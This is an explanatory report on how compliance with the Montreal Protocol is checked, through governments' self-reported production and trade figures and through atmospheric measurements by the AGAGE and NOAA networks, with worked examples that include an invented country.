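# Atmospheric monitoring and self-reported data in verifying the Montreal Protocol

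## What the Montreal Protocol limits and the two ways of checking it

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is an international treaty that limits how much of certain chemicals its members may make and trade. Most of these chemicals destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Governments signed the treaty in Montreal on 16 September 1987, and it now has 198 parties. In 2016 they extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little to ozone but warm the climate strongly. By October 2026, 175 parties had ratified this extension, the Kigali Amendment, according to a briefing note from the treaty's secretariat, *Kigali Amendment* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 2026).

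By most accounts the treaty has worked. Executive Secretary Meg Seki told the parties' November 2026 meeting that they had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review written by the treaty's own scientific panel and hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

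The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to whether countries are keeping to the limits, though. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a press release from a research institute in Colorado, attributes its size to the weather, specifically an unusually strong polar vortex. Checking compliance requires data on the chemicals themselves. Governments report how much their countries make and trade, and scientists measure how much is in the air.

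### The chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the Montreal Protocol's original target. They do not burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans, and to blow the bubbles in plastic foam. CFC-11 was used mostly in insulating foam and CFC-12 mostly in cooling equipment. The same stability lets CFCs drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of more than 100 years.

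Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) came next, as a stopgap. They contain hydrogen, which makes most of them break down sooner and lower in the atmosphere, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. The most common, HCFC-22, is an air-conditioning refrigerant and also a raw material for fluorinated plastics. HFCs, which contain no chlorine, then replaced both CFCs and HCFCs in cooling, foams, medical inhalers and fire suppression. HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year when the parties met in Kigali. According to the secretariat's briefing note, worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

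Carbon tetrachloride is an older and simpler chemical, with one carbon atom and four chlorine atoms. It was once used as a dry-cleaning fluid, a solvent and a filling for fire extinguishers. Today it is mainly used to make other chemicals. The treaty also covers halons (fire suppressants), methyl bromide (a fumigant) and methyl chloroform (a solvent).

### What counts as production and consumption

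The treaty uses two everyday words in senses of its own. Under the current text, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*:

production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved technologies − amount used entirely as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country makes 100 tonnes of a controlled substance, turns 60 of them into other chemicals and destroys 5, its production counts as 35 tonnes. If it also imports 10 tonnes and exports 20, its consumption is 25 tonnes. Consumption does not measure how much the country used that year, because its firms may have drawn on old stock or built up new stock, and it is an even poorer guide to how much leaked. A country that exports from a stockpile can have negative consumption. Recycled material does not count as production. Under Article 3, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text, exports to countries outside the treaty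 have not reduced the exporter's consumption since 1993, which closes an obvious loophole.

Feedstock is a controlled substance that a plant uses as raw material for another chemical. The 1987 wording, given in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's original *Article 1*, subtracted only destroyed amounts; the parties added the feedstock deduction later. The reasoning was that a molecule converted into something else will never reach the ozone layer, but some feedstock leaks before it reacts. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that emissions would be only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced. The scientific panel calculated in 2022 that ending feedstock emissions, as it then estimated them, would return ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes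 to 1980 levels almost four years sooner.

Article 1 does not define two other important terms, by-product and bank. A by-product is a substance that a plant makes unintentionally. For example, the reaction that produces HCFC-22 also produces some HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. A bank is all the material that factories have made and that has not yet escaped or been destroyed, including what is in foams, equipment and stockpiles.

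### One tonne of CFC-11

Following one tonne of CFC-11 makes the terms easier to distinguish. Plants make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride, another controlled substance, with hydrogen fluoride. Based on molecular weights, a tonne of CFC-11 needs at least 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, all of which is feedstock and is therefore excluded from the production figure. The tonne of CFC-11 counts as production in the year the plant makes it. It also counts as the producing country's consumption if the plant sells it to a foam maker at home, or as the importing country's consumption if the plant ships it abroad in drums.

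Suppose the foam maker is domestic. When its workers blend the CFC-11 with the other liquid ingredients, it remains a controlled substance because Article 1 covers mixtures. As the liquids react and harden, the CFC-11 boils and fills the foam with bubbles. Some of it escapes, say 100 kg. The other 900 kg ends up in the closed bubbles of insulating panels and is no longer a controlled substance, because Article 1 excludes any substance inside a manufactured product, unless the product is only a container for transporting or storing it. An imported drum of CFC-11 therefore counts as an import of CFC-11, but the gas in an imported panel does not.

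Suppose next that the panels lose 2 per cent of their remaining gas each year. (Both rates are assumptions, picked to keep the sums simple.)

| Point in the tonne's life | New entry in the treaty figures | In the bank | Released to the air so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant makes it | 1,000 kg of production and of consumption | 1,000 kg | 0 kg |
| Workers blow it into foam | none | 900 kg | 100 kg |
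| The panels have spent 20 years in a wall | none | about 600 kg | about 400 kg |

What happens to the last 600 kg depends on the demolition crew, who may crush the panels, bury them or send them to a plant that can destroy the gas. The treaty does not require them to have the gas destroyed.

The treaty figures count a tonne of CFC-11 once, in the year it is made, but the gas enters the air over several decades. A country that has stopped making CFC-11 can therefore truthfully report zero production and still emit it for a generation. If a factory hid the tonne from its government, the treaty figures would omit it, but the same amount of gas would reach the air. Unreported CFC-11 production came to light in roughly this way in the 2010s, through emissions that the reported figures could not explain.

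### Why the limits fall on making and trading

A fairly small number of chemical plants made the CFCs, but the gas leaked from an enormous number of refrigerators, spray cans and buildings. Inspectors can visit plants and customs officers can weigh cylinders, but nobody can measure every leak. Most of what factories make eventually escapes unless someone destroys it, so a cap on production also caps emissions, with a delay. The secretariat argues in its briefing note that controlling production suited HFCs better than the emissions controls of the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, because substitutes existed for many HFC uses. However, the treaty has little control over gas already in equipment and buildings.

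By-product HFC-23 is the exception because it is made unintentionally, so a limit on intentional manufacture would miss most of it. Since 1 January 2020, the HFC article in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text has required each party bound by it that manufactures HCFCs or HFCs to ensure that the HFC-23 its plants generate is destroyed "to the extent practicable", with approved technology and within the same year. The article does not set a percentage. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* also requires parties to report HFC-23 emissions for each facility, including equipment leaks, process vents and any HFC-23 that gets through the destruction devices.

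### Who runs the system

All member governments make decisions together at the Meeting of the Parties, normally held once a year. The Ozone Secretariat, part of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), collects the countries' data and provides administrative support for the meetings. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) reviews the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it at least every four years. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 assessment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on which substances industry can do without, what could replace them and at what cost.

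The Implementation Committee examines cases of possible non-compliance and proposes decisions to the Meeting of the Parties. In November 2025 the Meeting adopted all nine of the committee's proposals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), a reporting service that follows environmental treaties. According to *Expanding the Watch*, an article by the World Meteorological Organization, the Multilateral Fund pays for projects that help developing countries meet their obligations, and UNEP, the UN's development and industrial agencies, the World Bank or individual donor governments carry them out. The countries eligible for this help are known as Article 5 parties, after the article that gives them later deadlines. They are developing countries whose annual consumption of ozone-depleting substances was under 0.3 kg per person when the treaty took effect for them.

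### Reports and air measurements

Reported production can't be compared directly with measured concentrations, so analysts first convert both into emissions. For a bottom-up estimate, they start from reported production and calculate emissions from how much of the gas went into uses such as foam and refrigerators, how fast each one leaks, and how much gas was destroyed at the end. For a top-down estimate, they start from concentrations in the air and calculate the emissions that must have occurred, allowing for how fast the atmosphere removes the gas. The emission gap is the difference between the top-down estimate and the reported or expected emissions. In their instructions for the 2022 assessment, the parties told the SAP to compare the two kinds of estimate and investigate the discrepancies.

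Reports are useful because each figure comes from a particular government and covers a particular chemical in a particular year. If the figure is over the limit, the Implementation Committee knows which government to contact. But a government can report only what it knows and is willing to admit. An official may falsify a return, or may not know that an unlicensed plant is running in a distant province.

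Air can be measured without any factory's cooperation. An instrument on a remote coast will pick up CFC-11 from both a secret plant and an old building, but it cannot tell them apart. A global average also doesn't show which country a gas came from, and tracing it to its source takes stations close enough to catch polluted air before it disperses. Nor can instruments detect gas that is still in the bank. Of the hidden tonne above, they could at first have detected only the 100 kg that escaped during foam-making, and even that would be too small to notice in the global total. A whole tonne of CFC-11, spread evenly through the atmosphere, raises its concentration by about 0.00004 parts per trillion (ppt), meaning molecules per trillion molecules of dry air. Global monitoring can therefore expose cheating on the scale of kilotonnes, but not small-scale smuggling.

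An emission gap therefore gives the parties good reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that anyone broke the rules. Someone may have made the gas illegally, but old foam may also be leaking faster than the analysts assumed, a plant may be losing feedstock it was entitled to use, or the analysts may have the gas's lifetime wrong. The absence of a gap does not prove compliance either, since newly made gas can sit in foam for years. In 2022 the SAP said that CFC-11 emissions had fallen substantially after the discovery, but it could not say whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the estimates of banks were too uncertain and the monitoring network was too incomplete.

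Reported figures can be compared more directly with atmospheric estimates for HFC-23, because parties report its emissions and the comparison does not have to account for gas stored in old foam. The two figures still disagree. NOAA's 2022 assessment put global HFC-23 emissions at up to eight times the expected amount. It also listed unexplained emissions of carbon tetrachloride and five lesser-known CFCs.

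The 55-page executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Governments have found it hard to agree on improving either check. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they put US$695 million into the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. On HFC-23, they encouraged one another to voluntarily share emission estimates derived from observations, and asked the SAP for more analysis. They discussed new monitoring stations, mainly for the Global South, but could not agree on the operating arrangements for host countries. They also discussed better licensing and data reporting and action against illegal trade, but put these off until 2027.

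## How countries report production and consumption

Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, each party must report to the Ozone Secretariat every year how much of each controlled substance it made, imported, exported, used as feedstock and destroyed. The secretariat uses these figures to calculate the country's production and consumption, as the treaty defines them, and compares the results with the country's limits. Its staff work entirely from documents and have no power to visit factories.

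### Who collects the figures

In most governments, the data is collected by a small office, usually called the national ozone unit. Its staff ask companies how much they made, imported and exported, and check the answers against customs records and trade licences. Many countries neither make nor export controlled substances, so they report only imports.

Article 4B obliges parties to license imports and exports. Many governments also set a quota for each company. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must decide by 1 October each year how much HFC production and consumption to allow the following year. When it issued allowances for 2026, it penalised certain companies by withholding, retiring or revoking theirs. Governments that set quotas have their own reason to count carefully, but quotas also encourage companies that want to sell more to under-report.

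### What goes on the forms

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12* contains the current reporting forms, which date from 2024. Each country first answers six yes-or-no questions, then fills in one form for each "yes".

| Form | What the country enters | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imports | New and recovered amounts of each substance, and how much was for feedstock | The country each import came from |
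| 2. Exports | The same, for exports | The destination, though the parties have urged one another to give it |
| 3. Production | Total made, and how much was for feedstock at home | |
| 4. Destruction | Amount destroyed | |
| 5. Trade with non-parties | Imports and exports, except of HFCs | The trading partner |
| 6. HFC-23 emissions | Emissions from each plant | The amounts the plant generated, captured, used, stored and destroyed |

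Countries enter gross tonnes, and the secretariat then subtracts feedstock and destroyed material. Countries must enter a zero where they have nothing to report, because a blank could also mean that they forgot to fill in the entry.

Decision XXXVI/12 changed forms 3 and 6. On the 2018 version of form 3, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*, countries entered HFC-23 only in columns for captured gas. The new version has separate lines for HFC-23 that a plant makes on purpose and HFC-23 that it generates unintentionally. Form 6 has enough columns to roughly check reported emissions by subtraction, since any HFC-23 that a plant generated and did not capture, use or destroy must have escaped. But most of those columns are voluntary, and a country that fills in only the compulsory one gives the secretariat a single emissions figure per plant without the data needed to check it.

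Refrigerant blends can also cause reporting errors. A country may report the total tonnes of a blend and let the secretariat calculate the amount of each ingredient, or it may do the calculation itself. The version of Form 1 on the secretariat's website wrongly lists HFC-143a as an ingredient of two common blends, R-407A and R-407C. The list of mixtures in the same document correctly gives the ingredient as HFC-134a, which has about a third of the warming potential of HFC-143a. An official who used the form's percentages to calculate the ingredients of R-407C would overstate the blend's warming effect by almost 90 per cent.

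Countries must report each year's data within nine months of the end of the year, by 30 September, and the parties encourage one another to report by 30 June. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's text of Article 7 allows "best possible estimates" for the baseline years, against which the limits are set, where a country has no actual data. EU members report their own production, but the EU reports consumption for all of them together.

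### From tonnes to the limit

The basic definitions of production and consumption leave open what happens to feedstock that a country exports. The secretariat deducts it from the exporter's production. Its working formulas are in its annual data report, most recently the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Without the special terms for methyl bromide, HFC-23 and a few other cases, they are:

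production = total made − destroyed − made for feedstock at home − exported for feedstock

consumption = production + (imports − imports for feedstock) − (exports − exports for feedstock)

The last bracket keeps exported feedstock from being subtracted twice.

The secretariat then multiplies the tonnes of each ozone-depleting substance by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP), the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. HCFC-22 has an ODP of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 55 ODP-tonnes. For HFCs, the secretariat multiplies by global warming potential, the warming a tonne causes compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 CO2-equivalent tonnes. The limits apply to the weighted total for each group of chemicals, such as HCFCs.

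Talvia, an invented developing country, has one HCFC-22 plant. In 2025 the plant makes 10,000 tonnes. It sends 6,500 tonnes to a fluoropolymer factory next door, exports 500 tonnes as feedstock and 1,000 tonnes as refrigerant, and destroys 100 impure tonnes. Talvian firms also import 200 tonnes of HCFC-22 for servicing air conditioners and 300 tonnes of HCFC-141b, which has an ODP of 0.11, for making foam.

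| | HCFC-22 | HCFC-141b | All HCFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, tonnes | 10,000 − 100 − 6,500 − 500 = 2,900 | 0 | |
| Consumption, tonnes | 2,900 + 200 − 1,000 = 2,100 | 300 | |
| Production, ODP-tonnes | 159.5 | 0 | 159.5 |
| Consumption, ODP-tonnes | 115.5 | 33 | 148.5 |

For 2025, the Montreal Protocol limited developing countries to 32.5 per cent of their HCFC baselines. If Talvia's baselines are 500 ODP-tonnes for production and 400 for consumption, its limits are 162.5 ODP-tonnes for production and 130 for consumption. Its production is legal, but its consumption is 18.5 ODP-tonnes too high.

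Talvia could have complied honestly by recovering about 340 tonnes of HCFC-22 from old air conditioners and destroying it, because the formula deducts destroyed gas regardless of when it was made. This deduction can also make production negative, as in 2025, when Belgium's production of carbon tetrachloride was −4,378 ODP-tonnes. A negative figure means a country destroyed or exported for feedstock more than it made that year, by drawing on stockpiles or recycled gas. A country can therefore report zero or negative production even if its plants were running.

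### How the same tonnes can disappear

Talvia could also have complied on paper.

| What Talvia puts on the forms | Calculated consumption, ODP-tonnes | Against the limit of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| The true figures | 148.5 | 18.5 over |
| 500 tonnes of HCFC-22 refrigerant, sold at home, entered as feedstock | 121 | 9 under |
| The same 500 tonnes left out of total production | 121 | 9 under |
| The same 500 tonnes entered as refrigerant exports | 121 | 9 under |
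| The imported HCFC-141b left out | 115.5 | 14.5 under |

If Talvia invents an export, the supposed buyer's import figures won't match, and if it omits an import, the seller's export figures may reveal it. An investigator could test the false feedstock claim by checking whether the fluoropolymer factory made enough plastic to account for the extra 500 tonnes, but countries don't have to name the product or the factory on form 3. Gas that a plant makes and sells at home without reporting it is the hardest of these errors to catch, because no other country has a matching entry.

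Twenty parties reported using about 2.2 million tonnes of controlled substances as feedstock in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Years after the phase-out date, factories still legally made 179,037 tonnes of CFCs, and all but 49 tonnes were used as feedstock in the country where they were made. If companies had diverted 1 per cent of that production to other uses, it would have come to about 1,800 tonnes. A group that the parties set up to discuss feedstock ended its work in November 2025 without agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

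Countries may also stockpile a substance above the limit if they intend to destroy it or use it as feedstock in a later year. The European Union, France, Israel and Spain reported five such cases for 2024. By their own account, all four had rules to stop anyone diverting the stock.

Reclassification can be legitimate. Sri Lanka first reported 34 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide for 2024, against a limit of zero. It then explained that the fumigant was for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of goods, which the treaty exempts, and its reported consumption fell to zero. It had made the same correction the year before.

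Other corrections change the reported quantity. Mozambique revised its HFC consumption for 2024 from 1,184,182 to 652,110 CO2-equivalent tonnes, half a per cent below its limit. Eritrea's original figure was 17 CO2-equivalent tonnes over its limit, about as much as one 12 kg cylinder of HFC-134a, and its corrected figure was 4 tonnes under. These countries may have found real mistakes, but the secretariat's report records the new figures without describing any independent check of them.

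Errors in the baseline last longer, because the baseline sets the limit for every later year. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus an allowance based on HCFCs. Belize asked to cut its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 to 112,035 CO2-equivalent tonnes, which would lower its limit, so it is hard to see a motive other than accuracy. Mali wants to raise its baseline. It first reported average consumption of about 80,000 tonnes a year for 2020–2022 and now puts it at about 1.17 million. Its current limit is about 400,000, and it reported consuming 1.57 million in 2025. A country in that position has an obvious reason to revise its past consumption upward, although under the treaty's formula even the new baseline would be about 1.49 million, slightly below Mali's 2025 consumption.

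### How complete and punctual the reports are

Every party has reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and by late August 2026 only Armenia had not reported for 2024. But parties now report on time less often, especially by the June target.

| Year the data cover | Reported by 30 June | Reported by the 30 September deadline | Reported by late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 133 | 190 | 197 of 197 |
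| 2021 | 118 | 176 | 198 of 198 |
| 2023 | 81 | 163 | 198 of 198 |
| 2024 | 74 | 170 | 197 of 198 |
| 2025 | 95 | not yet due | 136 of 198 |

Some wealthy countries also report late. An addendum to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025) lists Austria, Iceland and Romania among the 16 parties that had not reported by 21 October 2025.

Even when a country reports on time, gas that a plant makes in January may not appear in its data until September of the following year, 20 months later. The Implementation Committee may then need another year to get an explanation. In August 2026, its list still included eight possible breaches from 2024 that it had not settled in 2025. Five had turned out to be reporting errors.

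Parties are also filling in their reporting forms more completely. Eight left cells blank for 2024, compared with 15 the year before, and all eight later explained the blanks or filled them in. HFC data are less complete, because only parties to the Kigali Amendment have to report them. In late August 2026, baseline data from five countries that had recently joined the amendment were overdue.

### What the checks can catch

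The secretariat's own check is mostly clerical. Its staff look for missing entries, apply the formulas and ask a country to explain any figure above its limit. They can spot a return that contradicts itself or reports a breach of the rules, but a false return will pass if its figures are consistent and within the limits.

Comparing trade figures is a stronger check because it uses a second country's data. For 2024, exporters named a destination for 99 per cent of the tonnage they reported, while importers named a source for 72 per cent, up from 31 per cent in 2012. Of the 167 importing parties, 71 named no sources. In May 2026 the secretariat sent each of 161 countries a summary of the exports that others reported shipping to it in 2024. Exporters get the equivalent summary of import data only if they ask. The secretariat invited 71 to do so, and 25 received it.

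By then the shipments were between 17 and 28 months old, so customs officers had little chance of finding the cylinders. The world totals don't match either. For 2019, parties reported 190,640 tonnes more imports than exports, and for 2024 they reported 35,676 tonnes more exports than imports. Much of this may have innocent explanations, since countries began reporting HFCs at different times, and a shipment that leaves port in December can arrive in January and be counted as an import in the following year.

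Licensing gives customs officers a document to check at the border and lets governments refuse shipments before they arrive. The system is still incomplete. The agenda for the committee's 2026 meeting included whether Djibouti and San Marino had set up licensing for HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record. Licensing also does not cover smugglers who never apply for a licence or gas that never crosses a border. The parties' November 2026 talks on licensing produced no new tools, not even voluntary ones, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary.

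The Multilateral Fund's factory audits were the closest thing to an inspection. The Fund paid China, India and several other developing countries to shut down CFC production in stages, on the condition that independent auditors checked the factories. The auditors compared production logs with stocks and with purchases of raw materials. A plant that hid some of its CFC-11 would still have needed carbon tetrachloride to make it, so the purchases could expose false logs. China's HCFC producers have since come under a similar arrangement. But auditors went to the plants covered by the funding agreements and had no reason to visit undeclared workshops. The Fund also does not pay for audits in rich countries.

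The treaty does not give the secretariat a right of entry, and the Implementation Committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. Checks on reported data all start from a declared plant, a declared shipment or a submitted form, so they are unlikely to find a factory that hides its production from its own government and sells the gas domestically.

### Why the parties rely on self-reporting

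One advantage of self-reporting is its low cost. The Protocol's trust fund, which pays for the secretariat's work and the parties' meetings, had a budget of $5.9 million for 2026, or about $30,000 per party, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. That figure excludes what governments spend on their ozone units and what the Multilateral Fund spends in developing countries, but an international inspectorate for every chemical plant, port and warehouse would surely cost many times more.

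The 198 governments are also unlikely to accept such an inspectorate. They have all accepted the reporting forms, and some use them to report exceeding their own limits, which they presumably would not do if they expected to gain by lying. North Korea reported HCFC consumption of 57.76 ODP-tonnes for 2023, against a limit of 50.7, as well as excess production, according to the Ozone Secretariat's August 2025 report. Israel reported HCFC consumption of 4.33 ODP-tonnes for 2024, against a limit of 1.6, and the Ozone Secretariat's October 2025 addendum lists the case as possible non-compliance "due to extraordinary national circumstances". By late August 2026, six developing countries had already reported excesses for 2025.

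The same returns can be summarized favorably or unfavorably. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The campaign group EIA (2025) counted 14 developing countries, out of 122 with usable data, that reported HFC consumption above their baselines. Some of these excesses later disappear when a country corrects its figures or gets a new baseline, so the count depends on when it is made.

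These admissions are good evidence that many ozone officers report what they find, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of the world total, because the countries making them are mostly small consumers. Mali, Mongolia and Samoa were the only parties with reported HFC excesses for 2025 by late August 2026, and together they exceeded their limits by about 1.2 million CO2-equivalent tonnes. China reported HFC production of about 1,530 million CO2-equivalent tonnes for 2024, so a 0.1% error in that figure would be larger than the three excesses combined.

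## How the gases are measured in the air

Two programmes provide most of the air measurements that scientists compare with countries' reports. Research groups in several countries jointly run one, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) network, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the other. Both began in the 1970s, about a decade before the Montreal Protocol.

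### How the networks grew

AGAGE began in 1978 as the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment (ALE), with stations on the coasts of Ireland, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. The Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (GAGE) replaced ALE in 1982, and AGAGE replaced GAGE in 1993. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the original purpose was to calculate how long each gas survives in the air, by combining the measurements with the chemical industry's own emission figures. Top-down estimates instead use the measurements and each gas's lifetime to calculate emissions.

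NOAA started measuring the gases in 1977. Its staff filled steel flasks at five or six remote sites (NOAA's pages give both numbers) and analysed the air in Boulder, Colorado. In 1986 it also began installing automatic instruments, first at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole, according to NOAA's *Chlorofluorocarbon-11 (CCl3F)*.

Both programmes relied at first on electron-capture detectors, which respond strongly to CFCs but weakly to many of the gases that replaced them. As manufacturers switched to those gases, the scientists had to change their instruments.

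| From | Change | Main gases added |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | NOAA: small steel flasks | CFC-11, CFC-12, nitrous oxide |
| 1978 | ALE: on-site instruments, 4 readings a day | The same three, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| 1982 | GAGE: a second type of detector, 12 readings a day | CFC-113, methane |
| 1988 | NOAA: new instrument, after a switch to larger flasks | Halons |
| 1991 | NOAA: mass spectrometer | HCFCs and HFCs |
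| 1993 | AGAGE: more precise on-site instruments, 36 readings a day | Carbon monoxide, hydrogen |
| 1994 | AGAGE: mass spectrometer with a trap at −50 °C | HCFCs and HFCs, now on site |
| 2004 | AGAGE: "Medusa", a mass spectrometer with traps at −165 °C | More than 50 gases in all, including HFC-23 |

### Where the stations are

AGAGE puts its stations on coasts and mountains, where much of the air has crossed an ocean or come from high altitude and has had time to mix. Even there, the air is usually not clean. Gerrand, Fillola and colleagues (2025) report the share of the time that clean air reaches nine of the stations, based on a weather model that traces where the air came from, in *A Machine Learning Method for Estimating Atmospheric Trace Gas Concentration Baselines*.

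| Station | Measuring since | Share of the time with clean air |
|---|---|---|
| Zeppelin, Svalbard | 2001 | 37% |
| Mace Head, Ireland | 1987 | 25% |
| Jungfraujoch, Switzerland | 2000 | 20% |
| Trinidad Head, California | 1995 | 12% |
| Ragged Point, Barbados | 1978 | 25% |
| Cape Matatula, American Samoa | 1978 | 46% |
| Cape Grim, Tasmania | 1978 | 30% |
| Gosan, South Korea | 2007 | 19% |
| Monte Cimone, Italy | 2004 | 8% |

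The shares are low partly because the test is strict. At Mace Head, for example, it excludes air from the tropical Atlantic, which may be clean but isn't typical of Ireland's latitude.

*Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (Western, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first seven stations in the table for global averages. Gosan and Monte Cimone are more useful for studying emissions from nearby countries. In 2018 the network also had stations at Shangdianzi in China, Mount Mugogo in Rwanda, and Hateruma and Cape Ochiishi in Japan, but none in South America or South Asia.

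NOAA collects air in flasks at about 15 sites and runs instruments that take hourly measurements at five. Its *Supplemental Information for GML/HATS Flask Data* lists 14 flask sites, eight of them on US territory. The others include Alert in the Canadian Arctic, the Greenland ice sheet and the South Pole.

### One sample, from the inlet to the reading

At Mace Head, a pump draws air from an inlet on a tower through tubing that does not give off gases of its own. To measure HFC-23, an instrument called the Medusa takes two litres of this air, which contain about 0.2 billionths of a gram of the gas. That is far too little to detect among the nitrogen and oxygen, so the Medusa concentrates it first.

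The air flows through a small trap that holds an absorbent material at −165 °C. HFC-23 and the other gases of interest stick to it, while most of the nitrogen and oxygen passes through. Controlled warming of the trap then vents or leaves behind most of the unwanted gases, such as carbon dioxide and xenon. The remaining gases collect in a second, smaller trap and leave it together in a short pulse when it heats up.

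The pulse enters a gas chromatograph, essentially a long, very thin tube coated on the inside. Some gases cling to the coating more than others, so the gases come out at different times. One of NOAA's tubes is 60 metres long.

A mass spectrometer at the end of the tube breaks the molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Scientists can therefore identify HFC-23 by its fragments as well as by when it emerges, which helps when two gases emerge together. An electron-capture detector is simpler. It maintains a small electric current, which drops when molecules containing chlorine or bromine capture electrons. It cannot tell two such gases apart unless they emerge at different times, but it is so sensitive to CFC-11 that the air only needs to be dried, not trapped. AGAGE still prefers this older method for CFC-11 at five stations because it gives more readings a day and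 a longer record.

Either detector produces a peak on a chart, and a larger peak means more gas. To turn the peak into a concentration, the instrument regularly measures air from a tank whose concentration the scientists already know:

concentration in the sample = concentration in the tank × (sample peak ÷ tank peak)

If the tank contains 36.0 ppt of HFC-23 and the sample's peak is 3 per cent larger, the sample contains about 37.1 ppt.

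### Removing polluted air

The wind at Mace Head sometimes turns and brings air from the rest of Europe, with plumes of gas from cities and factories. For the global average, AGAGE scientists remove these readings with a computer program. Western and colleagues describe the steps:

1. For each day, the program takes the lowest reading of every day in a 121-day window and fits a smooth curve through them. It subtracts the curve from all the readings, which removes the seasonal cycle and the long-term trend.
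2. It finds the median of what is left, and measures the scatter using only readings below the median. Pollution pushes readings up, so the lower half gives a fairer idea of how much clean air varies.
3. It rejects any reading further from the median than three times this scatter. If the scatter is 0.2 ppt, a reading 0.7 ppt too high goes out.
4. It repeats the process on the remaining readings. This time it also rejects borderline ones, between two and three times the scatter, if the reading just before or after was polluted.
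5. It averages the rest for each month.

Scientists leave pollution plumes out of the global average, but the gas in them still enters the average before long because winds gradually mix it into the clean air. They keep the plume readings and use them to trace emissions to regions. Between 2004 and 2016 the plumes at Mace Head shrank for gases whose emissions the treaty had cut and grew for unregulated ones, according to Prinn and colleagues.

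Gerrand and colleagues point out that the method smooths over rapid changes in clean air and doesn't detect when clean air comes from the wrong latitude. For instance, in summer Gosan often receives air from the Southern Hemisphere, which contains less of most industrial gases. Tracing each sample with a weather model avoids both problems but takes a lot of computing, so the team trained a neural network to imitate the model's classifications from wind, pressure and similar data.

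### Flasks or on-site instruments

Adding a site is cheaper with flasks than with on-site instruments. Someone has to fill the flasks and send them to a laboratory, but one instrument there can serve the whole network. An on-site station needs a building, reliable power, its own chromatograph and cooling system, and a supply of standard gas. NOAA started using glass flasks in the early 2000s partly because their startup cost was much lower than that of steel flasks, and it says they helped it expand its network.

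A single flask reading can be very precise. Staff fill two flasks at once, and for its newer instruments NOAA keeps the result only if the two flasks agree to within 0.2 ppt. All the flasks go through the same few laboratory instruments, so a difference between readings from Alaska and Tasmania is unlikely to come from the equipment. The main weakness is that storage can alter the samples. Methyl bromide, for example, degrades in steel flasks from the South Pole, and glass flasks have contaminated samples with CFC-113 and HCFC-141b, probably from their seals.

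Weekly sampling also gives only four or five results a month, whereas a Medusa takes about 600 readings. NOAA describes the monthly statistics from flasks as "poor at best" in a note in the records of the World Meteorological Organization's greenhouse gas data centre (WDCGG). The small number of samples matters less for a gas like CFC-11, whose concentration in clean air changes slowly, than for one with large seasonal swings.

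The biggest difference is that weekly flasks usually miss plumes. If a plume takes 12 hours to pass, a visit at a random time each week has a one in 14 chance of catching it, and the people who fill the flasks usually try to avoid polluted air. Weekly flasks are therefore poor at showing where a gas came from, though they are good at showing that global concentrations are higher than they should be. NOAA partly makes up for this over North America by also analysing samples from tall towers and aircraft.

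### Standards and precision

An instrument can only compare the amount of a gas in two samples, so the measured concentrations depend on the standard tanks. AGAGE's standards come from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Chemists there weigh tiny amounts of pure gas and dilute them, usually in artificial air, to make primary standards. They use these to calibrate tanks of real air, which they then use to calibrate the travelling tanks they ship to the stations. Slides by Vollmer, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Jungfraujoch*, show that at the Swiss station the travelling tank calibrates another tank, which the Medusa uses from day to day. Scripps rechecks travelling tanks after use, in case their contents have changed.

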